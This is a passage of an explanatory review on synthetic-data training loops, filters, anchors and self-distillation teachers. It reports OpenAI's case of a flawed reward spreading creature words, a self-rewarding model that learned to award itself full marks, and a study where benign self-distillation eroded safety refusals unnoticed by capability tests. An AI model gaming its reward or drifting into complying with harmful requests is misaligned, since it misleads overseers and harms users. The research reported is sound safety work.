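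The same pattern appeared in image generators trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Quality stabilised in the first network and kept getting worse in the second. The theory doesn't cover these generators because each one continued training from its previous weights.

The theorem assumes that each arrow supplies at least a minimum share of the training data and that sample sizes do not grow too quickly. A closed group could avoid collapse if its data grew fast enough. It could also avoid collapse if even one member began to receive real data in every round, because the others would then have a path back to a stable source.

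### Synthetic shares in language-model pretraining

Most of these chains involve small models. The largest study of synthetic shares, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang and colleagues (2025), covers more than 1,000 language models and used over 100,000 GPU hours. It compares ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web documents that a language model rephrased, and textbook-style material that a model wrote.

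Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text varied with model size and data set size, and tended towards about 30%. Training only on textbook-style text gave notably higher losses in many subject areas, especially with small data sets.

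All of these models are first-generation students, so the experiments show how useful one teacher's output is but cannot show whether errors would build up if the students became teachers. They are still relevant to strong collapse, which concerns a single generation. Kang and colleagues found no sign that rephrased text would degrade performance at foreseeable scales, while mixtures with textbook-style text followed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. One likely reason is that a rephrased document keeps information from the real document, whereas a generated textbook contains only information the teacher model had already learned.

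Smaller experiments on fine-tuning support this explanation. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares ways to use a fixed budget of training examples on physics and mathematics problems. Adding a new real question worked better than adding another generated answer to an existing question, at every budget in physics but only at larger budgets in mathematics. The apparent benefit of generated questions came only from increasing the total number of examples. When the totals were equal, extra answers to the real questions worked better.

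## When a filter or reward decides which outputs are kept

Most of the chains described so far trained on unfiltered output from the latest model. In practice, developers usually keep only some outputs, such as programs that pass their tests, answers that a reward model scores highly, or images that users chose. This selection can improve a chain for many generations, but it can also amplify a small flaw in the scoring.

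### Selection multiplies probabilities

Suppose an output's chance of being kept is proportional to a score wᵢ. A student that copies the surviving outputs exactly learns

s′ᵢ = sᵢwᵢ / Σ sⱼwⱼ,

where s is the previous student. The denominator is the same for every output, so in each generation the odds between two outputs change by the ratio of their scores. After g generations, they have changed by that ratio to the power g.

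For example, a model might use a certain phrase in 1% of its answers, with a filter that is 1.1 times as likely to keep an answer with the phrase as one without it. After one generation, the phrase appears in about 1.1% of answers, an increase too small to notice. The table shows how often the phrase appears in later generations, and how that changes if unfiltered original outputs make up a share α of each training set.

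| Preference for the phrase | Anchor weight | After 10 generations | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.6% | 54% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 91% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

An anchor always limits the phrase's growth, but a weak one may not limit it much. While the phrase is rare, each generation multiplies its probability by about (1 − α)w, where α is the anchor weight and w is the preference, and adds a little from the original data. If (1 − α)w is above 1, the phrase spreads until it is common. To keep it rare, α must be above 1 − 1/w, which is about 9% when w is 1.1 and 50% when w is 2.

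The effect on quality depends on what the scores reward. Unit tests that also measure speed will reject programs that give wrong results, which is an improvement. They will also favour fast programs over equally correct slow ones, which narrows the range of styles. If they accept a program that merely stores the expected answers, this shortcut will spread too.

### How accurate a checker has to be

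Selection cannot create an output that the model never produces, because an output with zero probability still has zero probability after it is multiplied by any score. But a model often produces good answers without ranking them above its bad ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of test matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time. A proof checker, a set of unit tests or a person choosing between answers can identify the good ones.

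The checker need not be perfect. Feng and colleagues analysed a task with two possible labels, where a filter keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student trained on the surviving labels becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. If wrong labels outnumber correct ones, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Suppose 70% of the labels are wrong, and the filter keeps all the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 labels, 30 correct and 28 wrong ones remain, so the condition is narrowly met.

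Such a small majority is enough only because the student can average out the errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating generated data as noisy labels ignores how a real model's errors depend on the input. If a model always mislabels one kind of case and the filter lets those labels through, more data will not correct the error.

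In the eigenvalue task, new transformers trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that had generated them. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues then tried imperfect filters, and the new models still beat the generator as long as the filter removed roughly half of the wrong answers. The theoretical limit would have required a stricter filter, since about 80% of the generator's answers were wrong.

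A second experiment shows that a model that writes better summaries is not always better at selecting them. Llama-2 7B was fine-tuned on an eighth of a news data set and then wrote summaries for all of its articles. Selecting the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best, and training on the top eighth even beat training on the full set of human summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting with it was about as good as choosing at random. Selecting with Llama-2 itself improved on the original model. Feng and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the additional articles, which provided new information even though the summaries did not.

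### Where repeated filtering leads

Those experiments cover a single round. Yi and colleagues studied many rounds of linear regression, with a verifier that accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the prediction from a reference set of coefficients. They prove that if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the chain converges to the reference coefficients, even when these differ from the true ones. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the end point. The verifier's reference has the same role as the base teacher in an anchored chain.

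Early gains can therefore reverse. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 1, the first model's estimate is 2 and the verifier's reference is 0.7. If each round closes a fifth of the gap to the reference, the estimate is almost exactly right after six or seven rounds, then keeps falling towards 0.7. The final model is still better than the first, because the reference was closer to the truth than the first estimate. If the reference had been −1, the final model would have been worse than the first.

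Yi and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 images of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model's distance from real images (FID) was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for an autoencoder trained directly on all 60,000. Filtering had transferred much of the information in the larger data set to the model. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest, quality stopped improving early or got worse. Without a filter, the digits degraded severely.

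### Filters trained to contract

Han and colleagues use a neural network to move a chain of estimates towards the truth by giving each generated data point a weight between 0 and 1. One part of the network's training loss penalises misclassifying points already labelled good or bad. The other applies when the weighted data would fail to bring the next estimate closer to a reference value by a required amount.

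The experiments cover only simulated bell curves with a known spread, where the chain has to estimate the mean. Han and colleagues ranked the generated points by their distance from the true mean and labelled the closest 70% good, so the filter was trained using the value the chain was supposed to find. The filtered estimates did stay closer to the true mean, but the graphed runs use sample sizes that grow with each generation, so they do not test the paper's main claim, that the chain converges with a constant sample size. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a known type of distribution and a good reference value.

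The labelling rule would also shrink the estimated spread if the chain had to estimate it. In one dimension, keeping only the 70% of points closest to the mean reduces the variance to 31% of its previous value. Under replacement, five such generations would leave 0.3% of the original variance, even with unlimited samples and a perfectly accurate mean.

### Adding weak answers from outside

Filtering alone cannot help with problems that a model never solves. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adds an outside labeller for these problems. In each round, the model attempts every problem several times, and a checker keeps a correct answer if there is one. The unsolved problems go to the labeller, who must answer at least a fraction β of them correctly. All the labeller's answers go into the training data unchecked.

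If β is 0.1, the set of unsolved problems shrinks by about 10% per round, so about 4% remain after 30 rounds. The guarantee takes more rounds because the model also has to learn the new answers. For β = 0.1 and an error rate of at most 5% on 7,000 problems, the theorem requires 58 rounds and about 170 attempts per problem in each round, if the outside answers have a small enough weight in training.

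The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The checker must never make a mistake, and the student must exactly reproduce the proportions of answers in its training data, however rare a problem is. The labeller's success rate must also stay above β as the easy problems disappear. Amin and colleagues concede that people working alone would probably succeed less and less often, but argue that these people could build on the improving model's nearly correct answers. The theorem covers only the problems in the training set.

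The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table shows accuracy on test problems. The chains ran for five rounds, and the model trained on human solutions had one round.

| Training data | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
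| The model's own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Its correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Filtering turned a loss into a gain on both tasks. Outside answers clearly helped in mathematics but made little difference to the Python test scores, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems. These answers came from the original Gemma model, which had a fixed budget of attempts and could concentrate them on fewer problems as the chain improved. Most of the new information therefore came from the checker.

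On the Python training problems, filtering alone raised the success rate of a single attempt from 22.7% to 62.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 69%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. With outside answers, the share solved at least once rose to 84%.

### Narrowing towards what the filter likes

Human choices are a less exact filter than an answer key. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a user who sees K generated images and keeps one. The user chooses an image with reward r with probability proportional to eʳ. When K is very large, and ignoring a factor common to all images, each generation multiplies an image's probability by eʳ, so g generations multiply it by e^(gr).

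This is also the target distribution of a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. g rounds of selection correspond to a penalty weight of 1/g, so the penalty weakens with every round. A company that trains on images its users liked is therefore optimising for their preferences, even if it doesn't intend to.

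With no original data, the average reward rises to the maximum and its variance falls to zero. If the first model gave the highest-reward outputs some probability, only those outputs remain in the limit, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model. The loss of variety depends on how many outputs share the highest reward. A proof checker gives every valid proof the same score, so different styles of proof can survive, whereas a beauty score that never produces a tie would eventually leave a single image.

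Original data limit this narrowing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when users choose one of K images, the KL divergence from the latest student to the original stays bounded if the anchor weight is above 1 − 1/K. With four images, that means more than 75% original data. This is the same threshold as in the phrase example, because choosing one of K images can multiply an image type's probability by at most K.

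With any filter, the divergence in the other direction, D(S), stays within the ln(1/α) cap described earlier if the student copies its target exactly. Even a weak anchor therefore keeps rare outputs from vanishing, although it may not keep a favoured output from dominating.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed a plane, the model was producing almost only planes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all, the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. With two-thirds original data, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose. The researchers kept one image in 20. At that rate, the proof would require more than 95% original data, so its condition is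 stricter than necessary.

Keeping all the old data does not prevent narrowing if the filter is biased. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital or bank that checks generated data against its own small, unrepresentative collection. For data that follow a bell curve, they prove that if each generation adds only the points closest to a fixed target, the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero. This happens even when all earlier data is kept, though more slowly than when each generation's data replaces the last. With the 70% rule and a target at the original mean, about 5% of the variance would remain after 100 generations.

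In the image experiments, ten parties each held an unbalanced part of the real data, and the filters kept a quarter of the generated images. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, random selection gave an FID of 106 (lower is better). Choosing the images closest to the centre of a party's real images gave 116, and matching the spread of those real images gave 115. Two methods that combined information from all the parties, without sharing the images themselves, gave 71 and 85. The two filters that relied on a single party's images also did worse than random selection on a second data set, but better on a set of faces.

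The filter can also change over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which people's preferences shift in response to the model's outputs, so the preferences and the model can drift together. The analysis again relies on reference data for stability.

A model that rewards itself has no outside standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) describes what he calls a toy project, in which a two-billion-parameter model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and its rating served as the reward. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they all ended up somewhat different. Some models wrote that they had human-like feelings, some wrote hyphenated nonsense, and at least one learned to write that its answer deserved full marks.

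### Creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) documents a case of a flawed reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

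The first clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained part of this, but the word was also becoming more common in responses generated without those instructions.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. That figure measures how widespread the preference was, but not how strong. Reinforcement learning applies a reward over many updates, so even a slight preference could have had a large effect.

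OpenAI attributes the model's habit of using creature words to a feedback loop in which the reward made these words more common, the company reused some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning data, and training on those outputs strengthened the habit. Some of these steps are supported by direct measurements, and others are inferences.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured in the audit |
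| The words were concentrated in Nerdy responses | Measured in ChatGPT use |
| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other responses | Inferred: during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Creature words got into later training data | Measured: many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data |
| Those data reinforced the habit | Inferred |

The inferences are plausible, but a common cause could also explain the parallel rise. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained with the reward, and another two that differ only in whether they were trained on the reused outputs. OpenAI reports neither comparison, so its account does not show how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reusing the outputs.

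The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favoured the creatures. It also filtered out training data containing creature words, which could have passed the preference on. The search had also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. This suppresses the words but doesn't remove the habit from the model. OpenAI also published a command for users who want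 the words back.

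## Language models that teach themselves: frozen, averaged and constantly updated teachers

The feedback loop behind OpenAI's creature words ran from one model version to the next. When a language model teaches itself, the whole loop can occur within a single training run, and the teacher may change after every step.

The usual method is on-policy self-distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. Each step has four parts:

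1. The student reads a problem and writes an answer.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, reads the same problem plus something the student did not see, such as a reference solution or feedback on the answer.
3. The teacher goes through the student's answer and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

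Suppose the student has written "17 × 6 =" and gives "102" a probability of 0.6. The teacher, with the worked solution in its prompt, gives "102" a probability of 0.95, so the training step raises the student's probability. Over many problems, the student may learn to do unaided what it could previously do only with the solution in its prompt. In the off-policy version, the teacher rather than the student writes the text.

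Self-distillation takes little compute because the teacher gives a signal at every token and training doesn't require complete answers. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics for 50 steps. Self-distillation took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 280 for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. But average accuracy fell from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation, and to 63.4% with reinforcement learning.

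### Forward and reverse KL as training objectives

The loss in the fourth part can use either forward KL divergence, from teacher to student as in D(S), or reverse KL divergence, from student to teacher.

The choice matters most when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher's distribution is an equal mix of two bell curves, centered at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the student can learn only a single bell curve.

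| Student | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve over both peaks (mean 0, standard deviation 3.16) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve on one peak (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the narrow curve for giving almost no probability to half of the teacher's outputs. Reverse KL penalises the wide curve for putting probability in the gap between the peaks, where the teacher puts very little. A student trained on forward KL therefore learns the wide curve, while one trained on reverse KL learns the narrow curve, which covers only one peak.

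Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove an exact rule for forward KL. It covers any model that ends in the standard layer for turning scores into probabilities. Once training has converged,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

averaged over the training contexts. The reason is that multiplying all the student's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 can no longer reduce the loss, which forces the student's entropy to equal its cross-entropy with the teacher. The wide curve obeys the same rule, since 2.11 + 0.46 = 2.57 nats. The remaining KL is the per-generation error, ε, so in a chain trained this way each generation adds ε to the entropy on those contexts.

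Reverse KL has no such rule. It usually lowers entropy. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulations of a very small language model, however, it raised entropy when the student had too many contexts to learn or the teacher's predictions were too spread out. If the student is already close to a teacher it can copy, the two objectives push it in almost the same direction.

### How fast the teacher moves

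A frozen teacher keeps the initial model's weights, and a live teacher always has the student's current ones. An averaged teacher follows the student with a delay. After each step,

teacher weights = γ · (old teacher weights) + (1 − γ) · (student weights),

where γ is the decay. With γ = 0.95 the teacher trails the student by about 20 steps, and with γ = 0.999 by about 1,000. *When Should the Teacher Move?* also covers periodic refreshing, which copies the student into the teacher every so many steps. Between copies, a bad fluctuation in the student cannot reach the teacher.

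The initial model's share of an averaged teacher shrinks towards zero, so the teacher is not an anchor in the sense of the earlier sections. With γ = 0.95, that share is 0.05% after 150 steps.

Suppose a model double-checks its arithmetic in 10% of its answers, and the extra information always raises the teacher's odds of doing so by 10%. At each step, the student closes a tenth of its gap to the teacher, measured in log-odds. We treat averaging the weights as averaging the log-odds.

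| Teacher | Answers with a check after 150 steps | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Averaged, γ = 0.999 | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Averaged, γ = 0.95 | 16% | 94% |
| Live | 32% | Almost 100% |
| Live, with the original model mixed in at α = 0.1 | 18% | 21% |

With a frozen teacher, the student learns the effect of the extra information once and then stops changing. If the teacher is constantly updated, each gain becomes part of the next teacher, and the extra information adds its effect again. An averaged teacher only slows this accumulation. Mixing in the original model stops it once the total change reaches (1 − α)/α times the effect of the extra information, which is nine times here (α = 0.1). An anchored chain with the same error in every generation settles in a similar way.

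The same calculation applies to useful and harmful habits, so a constantly updated teacher improves the model fastest if the extra information pushes it in a good direction and damages it fastest otherwise.

### Entropy collapse with a live teacher

Zucchet and Linderman tested these choices on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it for 150 steps on multiple-choice chemistry questions. The teacher was also shown a successful answer that the student had written in another attempt at the same question. They changed one setting at a time and tracked the average entropy of the student's next-token predictions.

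| Loss | Teacher | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between forward and reverse KL | Frozen | No collapse |
| Halfway between forward and reverse KL | Averaged, γ = 0.95 | No collapse |
| Halfway between forward and reverse KL | Live | Collapsed |
| Reverse KL | Averaged, γ = 0.95 | Collapsed |

Giving the teacher a correct answer makes it more confident. Reverse KL makes the student more confident still, and both effects carry over to the next teacher. The last row shows that averaging does not prevent this rise in confidence under every loss function. When entropy did not collapse, the settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

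Each chemistry result comes from one run, but the pattern reappeared with three random seeds on school mathematics problems, using the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training with a frozen or slowly moving teacher also stayed stable at learning rates where training with a constantly updated one had already collapsed. In runs ten times as long, with an averaged teacher, entropy levelled off within 500 steps under every loss tested, and only pure forward KL left it above its starting value. The effect of the extra information apparently fades as the student learns, whereas in the calculation above it stays constant.

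On-policy training itself did not cause the low entropy. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger models into Qwen3-0.6B, training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence changed entropy two to three times as much.

### Teachers that extrapolate

The teacher of Zhang's looped language model, described earlier, needs no extra information because it extrapolates from the model's own first and last passes. Without extrapolation, the teacher would be a frozen copy of the last pass, and the student would learn nothing from it because the two are identical at the start, which makes the loss and its gradient zero.

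Let r be the first-pass distribution, which stays fixed in the analysis, and s the student's current one. The refreshed teacher's log-probabilities are, up to a constant,

(1 + w) ln s − w ln r,

where w is the strength of the extrapolation. Subtracting ln r gives (1 + w)(ln s − ln r). This is the source of the growth by a factor of 1 + w per round mentioned earlier. The only distribution that the loop leaves unchanged is r itself, and any small departure from r grows.

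Suppose the first pass gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) and the last pass gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as before. Only "roof" gained probability. With w = 0.5, the first teacher gives it 21%. If that teacher stays frozen, the student reaches 21% and stops. If each round computes a new teacher, "roof" rises to 48%, 86% and then 99%, although it was the least likely word in the original model.

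Refreshing the teacher does not by itself cause this growth. Zhang notes that using the current last pass as the teacher, with no extrapolation, gives no factor above one. The mixtures in the earlier contraction theorem have a factor below one. Zhang did not train a model with the refreshed teacher, so the divergence is a mathematical result about idealised rounds. In single runs, the frozen version scored higher on average (63.69) than reinforcement learning (62.32) and self-distillation with reference solutions (61.77).

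### Failures that falling entropy would miss

A developer who watches only for falling entropy could miss a serious failure. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning, and finally with 100 steps of self-distillation using a frozen teacher and forward KL. They compared the resulting model with the released version of Qwen3-4B.

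| Measure | Failing model | Released Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's entropy, first and last ten steps | 0.41 → 1.29 | 0.24 → 0.22 |
| Size of the gradient, first and last ten steps | 0.35 → 0.86 | 0.39 → 0.18 |
| Forward KL from the teacher, first and last ten steps | 0.047 → 0.215 | 0.137 → 0.329 |
| Accuracy before and after | 33.7% → 3.5% | 62.3% → 57.9% |

The failing model's answers grew from about 14,000 tokens to 38,000, and the share in the required format fell from 95% to 6%. Li and colleagues recommend treating a simultaneous rise in entropy and gradient size as a warning. This would have caught the failure but not the smaller loss of accuracy in the released model, whose entropy hardly changed.

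Both students also moved away from the teacher they were training to match, while the training loss fell. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues capped each word's contribution to the loss at 0.05 but did not limit negative contributions. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true forward KL is 0.226, but the capped loss is 0.05 − 0.139 = −0.089, which is lower than the loss of zero for a perfect copy. From there, the loss pushes the student further from the teacher and towards higher entropy. The cap cannot fully explain the collapse, because the released model's loss also became negative. In tests on two other models, changing the cap did not reliably help.

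Changing the direction of the KL divergence was not a general solution either. With a frozen teacher, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points with reverse KL and 4 with forward KL. But a version of the same model built for long reasoning lost 10 points with forward KL and 1 with reverse KL.

In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report another failure that the training loss did not reveal. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to fix software, using GLM-5.2 as a separate, frozen teacher. The loss, a reverse KL calculated only over the student's most likely tokens, fell overall while the student became severely repetitive. Entropy rose at first and then dropped.

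This loss can also decrease as the student diverges from its teacher. Suppose the selected tokens have 99% of the probability in both models, so the loss is zero. If the student moves some of that probability to tokens outside the selection, leaving 90%, the loss becomes ln(0.90/0.99), or about −0.1. He and colleagues identify this as a possible cause of the repetition. A loss based on only the token the student had generated caused no repetition in the same model, and a smaller student, Qwen3.5-9B, improved with the loss that failed here. The failure occurred in one distillation run with an outside teacher, so it is not evidence about self-teaching loops in particular.

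### Losing refusals without training on harmful answers

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* used live teachers to test whether harmless feedback could make a model unsafe. The main experiments started from the open models Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B. The researchers trained them on 20 harmful requests that the initial models had refused or answered safely. The teacher's only extra information was a short comment, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". As a control, they used "Do not help with my request".

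The researchers updated each model after every answer. They then measured how often it complied with the 440 unsafe questions in SORRY-Bench, none of which were in the training set. With "Excellent" and text written by the teacher, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 after six passes through the 20 requests, and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 after four. When the students wrote the text, compliance reached 47% to 57% with "Excellent", but this took 30 to 50 passes. "I like Owls" had similarly large effects. The control comment left harmful behaviour about the same or reduced it.

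The pattern also held on StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers to 313 other requests are. The researchers also replaced the fixed comment with a simulated user told to be positive and accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to as much as 64%, and its StrongREJECT score to 41%, from about 11%.

If training continues long enough, the models degenerate and may, for example, repeat the feedback. The researchers excluded any model with more than 5% unusable answers, so nonsense that the judge mistook for compliance cannot explain the results. From the remaining stages of training, they selected the one with the highest combined harmfulness on separate validation questions. The figures therefore describe roughly the worst point of each run before the outputs broke down. Scores on school mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so a developer who tested only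 those abilities would not have noticed the problem.

The comments' effect is surprising because adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the initial models' prompts left compliance unchanged or reduced it. Testing the feedback on the first teacher would therefore not have predicted the outcome. The researchers hypothesize that the comments slightly change the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, which often determine whether a model refuses, and that repeated training amplifies the change. Consistent with this hypothesis, they found that the trained models differed most from the original in those tokens.

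Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the content of the extra information can matter less than its presence. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 48.5% when the teacher was given the solution to an unrelated problem and 48.6% when it was given the right solution. Both were slightly below the accuracy without training. With Qwen3-1.7B, giving the teacher wrong answers worked at least as well as giving it correct ones.

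The effect grew with model size. In the Qwen3 family, compliance changed little or fell in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) but rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). The researchers attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to information in their prompts.

Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not make the models unsafe. Some harmless requests did have this effect, but the researchers found them with the help of a model that was already misaligned. With those requests and student-written text, compliance rose to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Filtering out harmful requests therefore does not guarantee safety, but these results do not show how often the problem would arise by accident.

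### Would a frozen teacher or original data stop the change?

Freezing the teacher stopped the rise in compliance in the one version the researchers tested, which used "Excellent" and teacher-written text. Compliance also fell slightly when they trained the models on the first teacher's answers as ordinary text. In the frozen run, however, the student trained on the same 20 safe answers throughout, while the constantly updated teacher kept writing new ones. The comparison therefore shows that repeated updating was necessary, but not whether the changing teacher or the changing text mattered more. The researchers report no test of an averaged teacher, or of a frozen one scoring the student's own text.

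They also replaced some of the harmful requests with random harmless ones. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench.

| Harmful share of the 20 requests | Qwen3, teacher's text | Qwen3, student's text | Phi-4, teacher's text | Phi-4, student's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 75% | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 50% | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 25% | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

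Only one of the 12 trained models became safer. But the latest model still wrote the answers to the harmless requests and the live teacher still scored them, so this does not test original data as an anchor. An anchor would need the original model's answers or probabilities in every round, preferably on harmful requests. The simple calculation suggests that this would limit the change, although a weak anchor would allow several times more change than a frozen teacher.

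A model usually learns less from a frozen teacher, as in the experiments from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* mentioned earlier. But a live teacher made training diverge there. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model learning when it is appropriate to share private information. A live teacher degraded the model after a few epochs, and a fixed one became outdated. A very slowly updated average (γ = 0.9999) also lagged too far behind, while a faster one (γ = 0.99) could give better final scores but made training less stable.

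*PE-OPSD* (2026) tested an image generator over 500 steps. Training with a frozen teacher worked as well early on but peaked lower, and γ = 0.9 badly damaged the images. The best setting was γ = 0.999. With that setting, the initial weights still make up 61% of the teacher's average after 500 steps, so the teacher was closer to a frozen one than the word "averaged" suggests. In a longer run, the same setting would leave the initial weights with a much smaller share.

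Freezing the teacher can also be better for learning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares a frozen teacher with an averaged one at γ = 0.95 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The averaged teacher shortened the answers more and reduced performance further. The paper's explanation is that the model learns to express less doubt, and the next teacher then expresses even less. Zucchet and Linderman used the same γ and found that the averaged teacher behaved much like a frozen one, so γ alone does not determine whether a run is safe. The two studies also differed in the extra information, the task and the length of training.

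*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, calls for a systematic comparison of teacher updates with the extra information held constant, and suggests gradually reducing that information during training. In the simple calculation, even a live teacher would stop drifting if the reductions were fast enough to keep the total effect finite, but the student would also stop learning from the feedback.

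Periodic refreshing lets developers test the student before it becomes the next teacher. In the misalignment experiments, such a test would have needed to include harmful requests, because mathematics and instruction-following scores stayed normal.
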